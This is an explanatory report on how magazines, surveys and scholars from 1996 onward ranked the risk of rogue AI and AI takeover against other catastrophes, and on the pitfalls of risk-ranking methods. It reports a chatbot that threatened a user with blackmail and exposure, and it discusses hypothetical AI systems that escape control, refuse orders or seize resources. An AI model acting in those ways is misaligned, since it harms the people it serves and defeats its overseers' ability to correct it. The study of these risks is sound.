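# Rogue AI in risk rankings: how early lists and surveys judged the danger, and how the judgement has changed

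## What a rogue AI is and how a risk ranking works

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues aims its makers and operators did not intend and cannot correct. From the mid-1990s onwards, magazines, broadcasters, philosophers and conference organisers included rogue AI with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes in lists of ways civilisation could end. These lists, called risk rankings, order dangers by likelihood, severity, a mixture of the two, or votes. Some compilers put rogue AI near the top, some put it near the bottom, and some left it out.

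Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry about rogue AI in the early decades of computing, before the lists existed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The lists ranked rogue AI against other dangers, but its rank means little unless the reader knows what the compiler counted as rogue AI and how they ordered the dangers.

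### Rogue, misaligned or out of control

The mildest term in use is *misaligned*, which describes an AI system whose aims or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It was misaligned because it had learned the wrong goal, but nobody would call it rogue, since the researchers could retrain it or switch it off. More generally, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that fully shares its developers' aims will stay controllable, but one that does not may also stay under control if the safety measures around it are good enough.

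Unlike *misaligned*, which describes a system, *loss of control* describes a situation. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can handle a wide variety of tasks, operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". That last condition excludes most everyday AI failures. For example, an early version of one chatbot sent a user a message threatening blackmail, hacking and exposure. Nobody had intended the threat, but the developer could still change the chatbot or take it down. Bengio and colleagues also set aside *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their oversight weakens. A rogue AI is a case of *active* loss of control, in which the system's own behaviour undermines the people overseeing it.

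Other writers define loss of control differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared definitions from laws, official reports and research papers and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which doesn't require the loss to last. Stix and colleagues prefer to distinguish three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but still possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, criticise much of the literature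 for never explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can already lose some of it to AI far less capable than a human genius.

These differences greatly affect estimates of probability. A respondent who takes the broad reading of Chin and colleagues could put the chance of some loss of control close to 100%, but might, without contradiction, put the chance of the strict kind at a fraction of a percent.

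An *AI takeover* is a loss of control in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes it from a coup by people who use AI to seize power for themselves. He also distinguishes disempowerment from extinction, since humanity could lose its influence over how civilisation develops while people went on living. *Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally defined it, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The term describes only ability, so a superintelligence might do exactly what its operators wanted. Some definitions of loss of control that Stix and colleagues collected require superintelligence, while others require only a sufficiently capable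 machine.

Rogue AI also differs from two more familiar problems, misuse and malfunction. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam messages is misusing it, because the harm serves a human aim and the chatbot has worked as its user wished. An agent that loses track of its progress while booking a trip, and leaves its user without a hotel, has malfunctioned, because it has failed at the task without pursuing some other aim that its operators cannot correct. In the standard illustration of rogue AI, from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

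Rogue AI overlaps with other categories of risk. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. This starts as misuse and becomes a case of rogue AI only if the system then pursues aims that the person did not intend and cannot correct. Stix and colleagues add that a pure malfunction, with no misaligned aim behind it, could also cause a loss of control. "Loss of control" is therefore a wider category than "rogue AI", and a ranking that uses one label cannot simply be treated as equivalent to a ranking that uses the other.

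### What the compiler has to fix

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A ranking combines the two into a single order. That order is meaningful only if the compiler specifies the event, the time horizon, the measure of harm and the people asked.

The event being ranked is often hard to define. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked conference participants in Oxford about the total killed by superintelligent AI but about only the single biggest engineered pandemic, which is a narrower target. The way hazards are grouped also affects the ranking. *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) observes that any practical ranking must gather hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that doing so involves value choices with important consequences for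 the result. If a compiler files rogue AI, chatbot scams and lost jobs together under "AI", the entry may climb the list because of scams. Another compiler might split the same material into five entries, none of which ranks high.

Risk rankings cover periods ranging from months to a century. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* gives the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years and of malicious threats over two, because malicious threats can change faster. A danger with a steady 0.1% chance each year has a chance of about 0.5% over five years and about 9.5% over a hundred. This conversion doesn't work for rogue AI because nobody expects its yearly chance to stay the same. The danger depends on machines that may not exist when the period starts, so the same forecaster can rank it last for the next two years and first for the century.

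Rankings also differ in how they measure harm. Some compilers count deaths. The UK government scores seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, security and the environment. Bostrom's 2002 paper uses *scope*, the number of people at risk, and *intensity*, how badly each of them would suffer. Its most serious category is for disasters from which humanity could never recover.

A risk ranking may record one philosopher's judgement or the answers of many people. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on 1,302 respondents from business, government, universities and civil society, few of whom would have had reason to study the control of AI systems. A panel of AI researchers would know more about that subject but may know little about pandemics or war. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) reviewed the risk rankings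 of its day and found that categories and attributes varied widely in most of them, and that the compilers had not assessed whether the results were valid or reproducible.

### Three methods, and two dangers that change places

The simplest way to rank dangers is by probability. In 2002, Bostrom ranked sudden extinction scenarios roughly by how likely he thought each was to wipe out intelligent life, and he offered the order only as "a basis for further discussion". The method is sound there because every item has the same outcome. On a list that mixed extinction with recessions, the method would rank the worst dangers low because they are rare.

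Scoring likelihood and severity separately avoids that, though somebody still has to decide how to combine the two scores. On the UK government's grid, likelihood runs from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%) and impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). A pandemic from an unknown pathogen gets 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The top impact score has no ceiling, so a disaster that kills a great many people and one that kills everybody both get a 5. The assessors also score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes, and much of the worry about rogue AI concerns those extremes. AI as such is not on this grid. The government treats it as a chronic risk and assesses it by a different method, so its absence is not evidence of a low score. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary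 question, places loss-of-control scenarios in a separate AI risk register.

The remaining method is to count votes. The World Economic Forum asks each respondent to pick, from 33 risks, the one most likely to cause a material global crisis in the coming year. In the survey for 2026, geoeconomic confrontation came first with 18% of the votes, and armed conflict between states received 14%. The 18% is a share of respondents, not a direct measure of the probability of a crisis. The vote also ignores second choices, so a risk that all 1,302 respondents ranked second would have scored zero. The Forum partly makes up for this with separate severity scores, from 1 to 7, for every risk over two and ten years.

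An invented example shows how much the method can matter. Danger A has a 50% chance of killing a million people, and danger B has a 1% chance of killing a billion. Multiplying probability by deaths gives the expected deaths, the average toll over many imagined repetitions.

| | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger A | 50% | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Danger B | 1% | 1 billion | 10 million |

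The same facts about A and B produce different rankings depending on the measure. A is fifty times as likely as B, but B has twenty times the expected deaths. On a five-point grid, both would probably get the top score for impact, and A would rank higher because it is more likely. Voters would presumably choose A if asked for the most likely disaster and B if asked for the worst one.

Ranking risks by expected deaths also has a weakness, because the order can depend on a guess about the second decimal place of a percentage. B ranks above A as long as its probability is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the true probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, B still ranks higher, with a million expected deaths. If it is 0.01%, B falls to 100,000 and ranks below A. Statisticians can tell those probabilities apart for car accidents because they have records of past cases, but they have no such records for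 an event that has never happened.

### A million, a billion, everyone

Because the severity of a disaster is uncertain, some surveys ask about thresholds. Sandberg and Bostrom used three: at least one million dead, at least one billion dead, and human extinction, all before 2100. Each threshold includes any worse outcome, so "at least a billion dead" includes extinction. A consistent respondent therefore cannot give extinction a higher probability than a billion deaths, or a billion deaths a higher probability than a million. Adding the three probabilities together would be a mistake, because it would count extinction three times.

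Subtraction works on one person's estimates. Somebody who gives a 5% chance to at least a billion deaths and 2% to extinction has left 3% for disasters that kill at least a billion people but leave survivors. Somebody who gives 5% to both believes, in effect, that a disaster of this kind that killed a billion people would kill everyone. A *median estimate* is the middle answer in a group, with half the respondents at or above it and half at or below. Subtracting one median from another is unsafe because the medians for two thresholds may come from different people.

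An *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, does not fit neatly on this ladder. A war that killed a billion people would not be existential by Bostrom's definition if the survivors could rebuild. An AI takeover might be existential even if it killed hardly anyone, provided it left people permanently without a say in their future. Whether a survey counts deaths or existential catastrophes therefore determines which of these events it includes.

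### Existence, escape and deaths

A single entry for rogue AI in a ranking combines three judgements: whether machines capable of going rogue will exist within the period, whether any of them will then escape human control, and how many people will die if one does. Some definitions also combine these questions. Yoshua Bengio's blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans", which makes mass harm part of the definition.

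In a later post, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the problem apart. Readers estimate the probability of four statements, all on the assumption that regulation does not change. Statement A is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that, given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic. C is that, given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defences will hold even so. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

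P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Because B is misuse, the formula covers more than rogue AI. Dropping B gives the risk from rogue AI alone, P(A) × P(C) × (1 − P(D)), where D now means defence against a misaligned system. The number of deaths would still need a separate estimate, because Bengio also counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic.

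Because the factors are multiplied, one factor near zero brings the whole product near zero, however high the others are. Someone who ranks rogue AI last may think that the machines will never exist, that people will keep control of them, or that a runaway system would do limited damage. Evidence that the machines exist would refute only the first of these views.

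## Popular lists of ways the world could end, 2000 to 2012

In October 2000 the American science magazine *Discover* published *20 Ways the World Could End* (Powell, 2000), which opened its entry "Robots take over" dismissively. Films, television and comic books had told that story for decades, Powell wrote, and there were still no smart robots. Over the next twelve years, other compilers ranked AI near the top of their lists, ranked it second from the bottom, or left it out. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they were rating.

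### Judging robots by their absence

Robots were item 16 of 20 in *Discover*, but Powell ordered the threats by cause rather than by danger. The list started with eight natural disasters and ended with alien invasion, divine intervention and the possibility that life is a dream. Robots came under "willful self-destruction", between global war and mass insanity. Powell did not give the robot threat odds or a score.

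Powell's mockery of the robot danger seems inconsistent with the rest of his article. In the entry on asteroids, he warned that a "cheesy Hollywood treatment" makes a danger hard to take seriously, yet he treated films about robots as a reason to dismiss that danger. He also took seriously a disaster caused by microscopic robots that copy themselves, which did not exist either, but which he expected engineers to be able to build within a few decades. By that standard he should have asked when somebody could build a smart robot, a question he could not settle by looking around in 2000. The joke was also out of date by the time the entry reappeared unchanged in *How the World Ends* (Powell and Martindale, 2023), when millions of people were using chatbots.

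After the opening joke, Powell reported that Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics department at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to match human intelligence by 2040 and then surpass it. Apart from the joke, the entry doesn't discuss whether such machines would escape control. Powell then described the hope, shared by Moravec and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, that people would merge with their machines, and he left readers to decide whether that would be the end of humanity or its next stage.

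Moravec based his date on a calculation in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article. He started with the retina, whose circuits detect edges and movement about 10 million times a second. He knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits. Scaling up by weight and rounding, he got 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain, at least a million times what a typical personal computer could do in 1999.

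A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings. In the 1990s, computing power for a given price doubled every year, so at that pace the increase would take 20 years. Moravec allowed 30 or 40 years, which fits the doubling times of 18 months to two years that he gave for earlier decades and leads to roughly 2040. This estimate covers only the hardware. Moravec assumed that machines with enough computing power would eventually acquire human mental abilities, but he accepted that he might be wrong. If so, he wrote, researchers would find skills that robots could not learn even with as much computing power as a brain.

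Moravec also expected that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In October 2010, *Discover* returned to the subject with *30 Ways the World Could End* (Powell, 2010), which added ten threats and sorted the original twenty into "plausible", "possible but extremely unlikely" and "indeterminate". Powell called the odds of a robot takeover indeterminate because the technology had made "only modest progress since 2000", a fair description given what Moravec had expected by 2010.

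Powell rated the danger from robots "indeterminate", a term he used for things that had never happened or that relied on mechanisms "beyond science". The category also included alien invasion and divine intervention. The term did not mean unlikely, because he put extremely unlikely events, such as gamma-ray bursts and stray black holes, in a separate category. He applied the "indeterminate" label unevenly, calling a biotech disaster plausible while noting that nobody had yet designed a deadly pathogen.

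Machine intelligence appeared again in the 2010 article, among the new threats. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was predicting a "singularity" in 2045, when human and machine intelligence would become indistinguishable and progress would speed up beyond imagining. Powell thought this "indeterminate, but likely", arguing that people had already begun to merge with their machines. He therefore considered machines more likely to transform humanity than to overthrow it.

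### What the *Guardian* rated as "High"

An April 2005 article in the British newspaper the *Guardian*, "What a way to go", seemed to reach a much more alarming verdict. The journalist Kate Ravilious asked ten scientists to name the biggest danger to Earth. The article described in words how likely each threat was in the next 70 years and gave it a danger score out of 10. The score appears to measure how much harm the event would do if it happened, since the highest went to a black hole swallowing the planet.

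| Threat | Event to which the chance refers | Chance within 70 years | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Warming of more than 2°C | High | 6 |
| Telomere erosion | A crash in the human population | Low | 8 |
| Viral pandemic | A viral pandemic | Very high | 3 |
| Terrorism | A major attack | Very high | 2 |
| Nuclear war | A global nuclear war | Low | 8 |
| Asteroid impact | A large asteroid hitting Earth | Medium | 5 |
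| Robot takeover | Super-intelligent robots | High | 8 |
| Cosmic rays from an exploding star | An encounter with a supernova | Low | 4 |
| Super-volcanoes | A super-volcano | Very high | 7 |
| Black hole | Earth swallowed | Exceedingly low | 10 |

(Telomeres are the protective caps on chromosomes, and the fear was that they might be getting shorter from one generation to the next.)

Robots are among the worst threats in this table. They share a danger score of 8 with nuclear war and telomere erosion, but the newspaper gave those two only a low chance of happening. It did not combine the two columns. Numbering the chances from 1 for "exceedingly low" to 5 for "very high" and multiplying by the danger score puts super-volcanoes first with 35, robots second with 32 and climate change third with 24.

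The multiplication is unsound because the second column measures different things for different threats. The *Guardian* rated the chance that a nuclear war would happen, but for robots it rated only the chance that super-intelligent ones would exist, not the chance that they would turn on anybody. If it had treated nuclear war the same way, it would have rated the chance that nuclear weapons exist, which is 100%, and nuclear war would have ranked first.

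The robot entry therefore covers whether the machines will exist and, with its danger score, arguably how much harm they would do, but not whether they would escape control. Suppose "High" means a 70% chance that such robots will exist. The chance of a takeover is then 0.7% if they would take over in 1% of cases, and 35% if they would in half. The *Guardian*'s rating is consistent with both figures.

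The expert on robots was again Moravec, who looked forward to the machines. Elon University's database of predictions records his view, from a 1995 interview in *Wired*, that being superseded by them was the best thing people could hope for. His confidence that they would arrive supports the "High" but not the 8, because he did not regard their arrival as a disaster.

### Countdowns and odds

In June 2006 the Sci Fi Channel broadcast a two-hour programme in which experts would count down the top ten ways everyone could die, according to *Countdown to Doomsday* (Diaz, 2006). In *Doomsday review*, the astronomer Phil Plait reviewed what seems to have been the same programme. He found most of it accurate, but some parts made him wince, including a robot uprising, which he did not think people needed to worry about much.

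ABC, one of the large American networks, followed on 30 August with "Last Days on Earth". According to the catalogue entry in TheTVDB's *Last Days On Earth* (2015), the presenter Elizabeth Vargas explored seven scenarios and assessed how likely each was. Wikipedia's *Last Days on Earth* gives the order, from least to most likely:

1. the death of a star, through a gamma-ray burst or a black hole
2. AI takeover
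3. a supervolcano
4. an asteroid
5. nuclear war
6. a pandemic
7. climate change

AI ranked second from the bottom, but the list was presented as the seven most likely ways for human life to end. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are, so an AI takeover could be nearly as likely as a climate disaster or a million times less likely.

The programme did consult people who knew about AI. Video Detective's cast list for *Last Days on Earth* includes the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, and Wikipedia names Kevin Warwick among the contributors. Warwick had argued in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997) that humans would soon lose their dominance to machines.

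*Changes in Our Solar System* (ABC News, 2006), published two weeks before the broadcast, includes excerpts from Vargas's conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also took part in the programme. In them, Hawking called nuclear war probably the greatest threat "at the present time". He also named global warming and engineered viruses, and expected new technologies to add to the dangers, but he did not mention AI. The programme ranked both climate change and pandemics above nuclear war, so its order matches neither Hawking's view nor Warwick's published one. The order was probably the producers' own compromise among many specialists, each of whom knew one hazard well.

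In September 2010, Scientific American's *Laying Odds on the Apocalypse* gave numerical odds for eight scenarios instead of just ranking them, and scored the destruction from 1 ("localized chaos") to 10 ("good-bye, universe"). The magazine described the odds as informed conjecture based on researchers' opinions. Each estimate covered its own period, from ten years to a trillion years, so readers can't compare the odds as printed.

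Comparing the odds requires a common period, here a century. If an event has probability *p* over *T* years and its yearly chance stays the same, its probability over a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(100/*T*). For nuclear war, odds of one in 30 over ten years become 1 − (29/30)^10, or about 29%, over a century.

| Scenario | Published odds | Converted to 100 years | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer pandemic | 1 in 2 in 30 years | 90% | 4 |
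| Runaway global warming | 1 in 2 in 200 years | 29% | 3 |
| Solar superstorm | 1 in 20 in 15 years | 29% | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 30 in 10 years | 29% | 6 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 100 in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 5 |
| Giant asteroid | 1 in 1 million in 100 years | 0.0001% | 9 |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 1 in 15 in 100 million years | 0.000007% | 7 |
| A new universe engulfing this one | 1 in 1 billion in 1 trillion years | 1 in 10 billion billion | 10 |

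As printed, global warming looks fifteen times as likely as nuclear war. Over the same century the two are equal, and so is a solar storm that knocks out power grids. (The conversion is crude for warming, whose yearly chance would hardly stay constant.)

The article's odds were also guesses, and less reliable than their precision suggests. It printed "one in 2" for a pandemic even though Joseph Fair, the pandemic specialist whom the magazine quoted, declined to predict when the next one might strike. Kennette Benedict, the publisher of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought it more likely than not that terrorists would attack a city with small nuclear weapons within 15 years. That period ended in 2025 without such an attack, though one miss on a better-than-even forecast doesn't discredit a forecaster.

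The lists also disagree widely about natural disasters. The *Guardian* rated a supervolcano within 70 years very likely, while *Scientific American*'s odds work out at about 1 in 1,400 over the same period. ABC ranked an asteroid above a supervolcano, but *Scientific American* made a supervolcano 200 times as likely as the impact of a three-kilometre asteroid and a thousand times as likely as that of a ten-kilometre one. Part of this must come from different definitions of the events. Even so, the compilers differed this much despite geologists' long record of eruptions and impacts. There was no record at all for rogue AI, so a difference of a few places in its ranking carries very little information.

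AI does not appear in *Scientific American*'s list, and the article gives no reason. The editors can hardly have thought it too improbable or fanciful, since they included a new universe that would expand at nearly the speed of light and engulf this one. Alexander Vilenkin, the cosmologist who explained that scenario, was willing to bet a large sum that it would not happen in the next trillion years. The lack of a firm expert estimate would not have kept AI out either, given how the magazine handled pandemics. The omission shows that two science journalists and their editors could survey doomsday in 2010 without AI seeming an obvious gap, but it does not amount to a low estimate of the risk.

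### A vote among people who had read the arguments

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, had thought about AI far more than most magazine readers. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had long warned that a superintelligence could be lethal. In its yearly surveys, readers chose the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. One option was "unfriendly AI", the forum's usual name for a powerful AI with aims harmful to people, which is close to what this report calls rogue AI.

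In *2011 Survey Results* (2011), which covers 1,090 respondents, an engineered pandemic received 14 more votes than unfriendly AI. In *2012 Survey Results* (2012), which covers 1,195 responses, the pandemic led by a wide margin and unfriendly AI fell to third place, behind environmental collapse.

| Disaster | Votes in 2011 | Share | Votes in 2012 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 | 17.8% | 272 | 23.0% |
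| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 16.5% | 160 | 13.5% |
| Nuclear war | 151 | 13.9% | 155 | 13.1% |
| Environmental collapse | 145 | 13.3% | 171 | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 12.3% | 137 | 11.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 89 | 8.2% | 99 | 8.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 46 | 4.2% | 49 | 4.1% |
| Asteroid | 46 | 4.2% | 43 | 3.6% |

(The 2011 summary prints 12.3% for environmental collapse, but 145 out of 1,090 is 13.3%.)

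The drop for AI may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Only 38.7% of the 2012 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey, so the two polls mostly reached different people. The way the survey divided its options also affected how AI compared with other risks. If the survey had offered a single entry for pandemics, that entry would have received 26% of the votes in 2011 and 31% in 2012, and AI would have appeared much further behind with the same number of votes.

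As in the World Economic Forum's survey, these shares count only first choices and are not probabilities. If every respondent gave an engineered pandemic a 10% chance and unfriendly AI 9%, AI's share would be zero. The shares can also overstate a risk, because somebody who thinks all eight disasters very unlikely still has to pick one. A vote for AI from a respondent who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as much as a vote from one who gives it a one-in-two chance.

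The surveys asked for a probability only for all the disasters together. In both years the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe on that scale, implying a 20% chance of one. (The astronomer Martin Rees had been more pessimistic, giving civilisation about even odds of surviving the century, though civilisation could collapse with far fewer deaths.) AI's 13.5% of the vote is not a probability, so multiplying it by the surveys' 20% to get 2.7% would not give a sound estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

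The votes can't support that figure. Suppose every voter in 2012 put the total at exactly 20% and divided it among the eight disasters without overlap. Someone who voted for AI must have given it at least 2.5%, an equal share, and could have given it the whole 20%. Someone who voted for another disaster could have given AI anything from nothing to just under 10%. Since 160 of the 1,086 votes went to AI, the average probability for AI could lie anywhere between about 0.4% and 11.5%. Asking voters for a percentage for each disaster would have shown what the average was.

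The deadline also gave some people a reason to vote for something other than AI, however lethal they thought an unfriendly AI would be. In the 2011 survey, the median estimate for when the singularity would come was 2080, but a quarter of those who gave a date said 2150 or later, at least half a century too late to count. Many votes for other risks may therefore have reflected beliefs about when AI would arrive rather than how dangerous it would be.

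The forum's own culture probably pushed the result upwards to some extent. One reader's analysis of 822 of the 2011 respondents found that people with stronger ties to the community were more likely to choose unfriendly AI. Reading more of the arguments may have convinced them, or people who were already convinced may have been more likely to stay, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations. Working with computers made little difference. In 2012, respondents in computing jobs gave unfriendly AI 14.4% of their votes, compared with 13.5% overall. Even on a site with this history, more than four in five respondents did not choose AI.

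The 90% threshold is much stricter than the billion-death threshold. The world had about seven billion people in 2011, so a disaster had to kill more than six billion to qualify. One that killed two billion would not have counted, nor would an AI takeover that left most people alive.

### The lists side by side

| List | Method | Place for AI | What the entry judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, *Discover*, 2000 | 20 threats in groups by cause, without odds | Item 16, which is not a rank | Whether smart robots existed or soon would |
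| *Guardian*, 2005 | Chance in words over 70 years, and a danger score out of 10 | "High" and 8 | Whether super-intelligent robots would exist, and the harm they could do |
| ABC, "Last Days on Earth", 2006 | Countdown of seven threats by likelihood | Second from the bottom | How likely an AI takeover was, relative to six other threats |
| Scientific American, September 2010 | Odds over differing periods, and a destruction score out of 10 | Absent | Nothing about AI |
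| Powell, *Discover*, October 2010 | Three categories of likelihood in words | "Indeterminate" | How far the technology had come since 2000 |
| *2011 Survey Results* | One vote each for the disaster likeliest to kill over 90% of people by 2100 | Second of eight, with 16.5% | Existence, escape and deaths together |
| *2012 Survey Results* | The same vote | Third of eight, with 13.5% | Existence, escape and deaths together |

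## Expert rankings of catastrophic risks, 1996 to 2015

While magazines were compiling their lists, few scholars wrote about human extinction. Bostrom (2009) counted three serious recent books, by the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and the American jurist Richard Posner, and one major paper, his own from 2002. All four works included machine intelligence among the dangers, but they described different kinds of machines.

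### Leslie, Rees and Posner

Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) contains the earliest of these lists. The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced it in his review of the book, "Apocalypse sooner or later" (Times Higher Education, 1996). Leslie started with seven well-recognised risks, such as nuclear war and disease. He then added risks that people often overlooked, seven natural and nine man-made, and finished with risks from philosophy, such as Schopenhauer's pessimism. "Disasters connected with computers" came fourth among the nine man-made risks. The list is probably not in order of importance, because the first of the nine was an unwillingness to rear children.

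In *The end is nigh*, an article published shortly before the book, Leslie (1996) compared the threat from computers with that from "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves until they have used up everything else. Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away, so full-sized computers were the main threat in the near future. They helped to control nuclear weapons, to a degree that was kept secret, and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically. Many AI researchers also expected machines to overtake people within a century, and several thought it might be good if machines then replaced everybody. Leslie wrote that at least one expert was working towards this, and that the computers might soon be doing so themselves. Only that last possibility is rogue AI, because a breakdown is a malfunction and the researchers would be replacing humanity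 on purpose.

Leslie gave no separate probability for computers. He first guessed a 5% chance of extinction from all causes within five centuries, then raised it to 40% because of the *doomsday argument*, devised by the cosmologist Brandon Carter. About one in ten of the humans who have ever lived are alive now. People alive today have an ordinary place in human history if humanity dies out soon, but belong to an early minority, perhaps one in 10,000 or fewer, if it fills the galaxy. Being in an ordinary place is less surprising, so, according to the argument, an early end is more likely than it first seemed.

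Leslie raised the odds of extinction from 5:95 to 40:60, a factor of about 13. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, comparing one in ten with one in 10,000 would have multiplied the odds by 1,000 and produced a risk of 98%, so he must have applied the argument in a much weaker form. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), Leslie mentions such a form, which allows for the world probably being indeterministic. Both forms depend only on how many people will ever live. They raise the odds of every cause of early extinction together and don't help determine which is the most dangerous.

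In the book, Leslie put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps 70%. Bracewell complained that this was only what Leslie felt inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically because the total could not exceed 100%. Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk avoids this problem if the risks are independent. Ten independent risks of 5%, for instance, give a combined risk of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To do this calculation, Leslie would have had to assign a probability to the risk from computers, which would have given it a rank among the others.

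Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) became known for its even odds. The subtitle applies them to "humanity's survival", but the sentence from the book quoted in Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot* applies them to the survival of "our present civilisation" to the end of the century. According to Turney's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* (2003), the book's threats included super-intelligent robots, but "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees most. Rees had bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020.

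*A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees 2003), an article published two weeks before the book, does not mention intelligent machines as a danger. Rees was worried about how many people would soon be able to cause a disaster. If a million people could each start a global catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a catastrophe that year would be about 63%. This reasoning leads naturally to engineered viruses, which a single embittered person might release, and it doesn't require a machine with aims of its own. In his contribution to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), Rees expected machines to dominate culture in the far future, but his nearer example was still one of misuse, a "hyper computer" that could let its controller dominate international finance and strategy.

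Posner came closest to the modern idea of rogue AI. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a page by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He expected robots to reach human intelligence within decades and surpass it soon afterwards, and he thought they might then have as little regard for people as people have for chimpanzees. He thought they could be destructive without being conscious, and might "turn on their creators" unless people programmed them carefully. He also imagined robots becoming self-aware and refusing to take orders from a less intelligent species. MIRI contrasts this with the view of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expect danger without rebellion because almost any goal gives a powerful machine a reason to acquire resources.

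Posner seems to have known hardly any earlier writing on AI risk apart from Ray Kurzweil's, so his worry counts as a partly independent judgement. But he did not give AI a leading place. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) describes Posner's book as an examination of four risks, including asteroid impacts and a catastrophic chain reaction. A Mises Institute review mentions superintelligent robots only as a further concern outside the four main topics, and quotes Posner's fear that they might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". A survey that counted deaths would include the first outcome but could miss the other two.

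### Bostrom's order of 2002

Bostrom ranked the dangers explicitly. He divided existential risks into four categories with deliberately plain names. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation gradually loses everything of value. He ordered the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction:

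1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which everyone is unknowingly living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. an accident with nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. a physics disaster, such as an accelerator experiment that destroys the planet
9. a natural disease
10. an asteroid or comet
11. runaway global warming

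Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion and disclaimed "any firm assertions". He thought decisions have to rest on the best current guess, so a danger that nobody can rule out is a real risk even if it later proves impossible. The third entry, for example, is the shutdown of a simulation we may be living in. Nobody has evidence of such a simulation, but Bostrom had published an argument for taking the possibility seriously, and he thought it would be dishonest to omit it until somebody refuted the argument. On the same reasoning, superintelligence could rank six places above asteroids even though it did not exist and asteroids had struck Earth many times.

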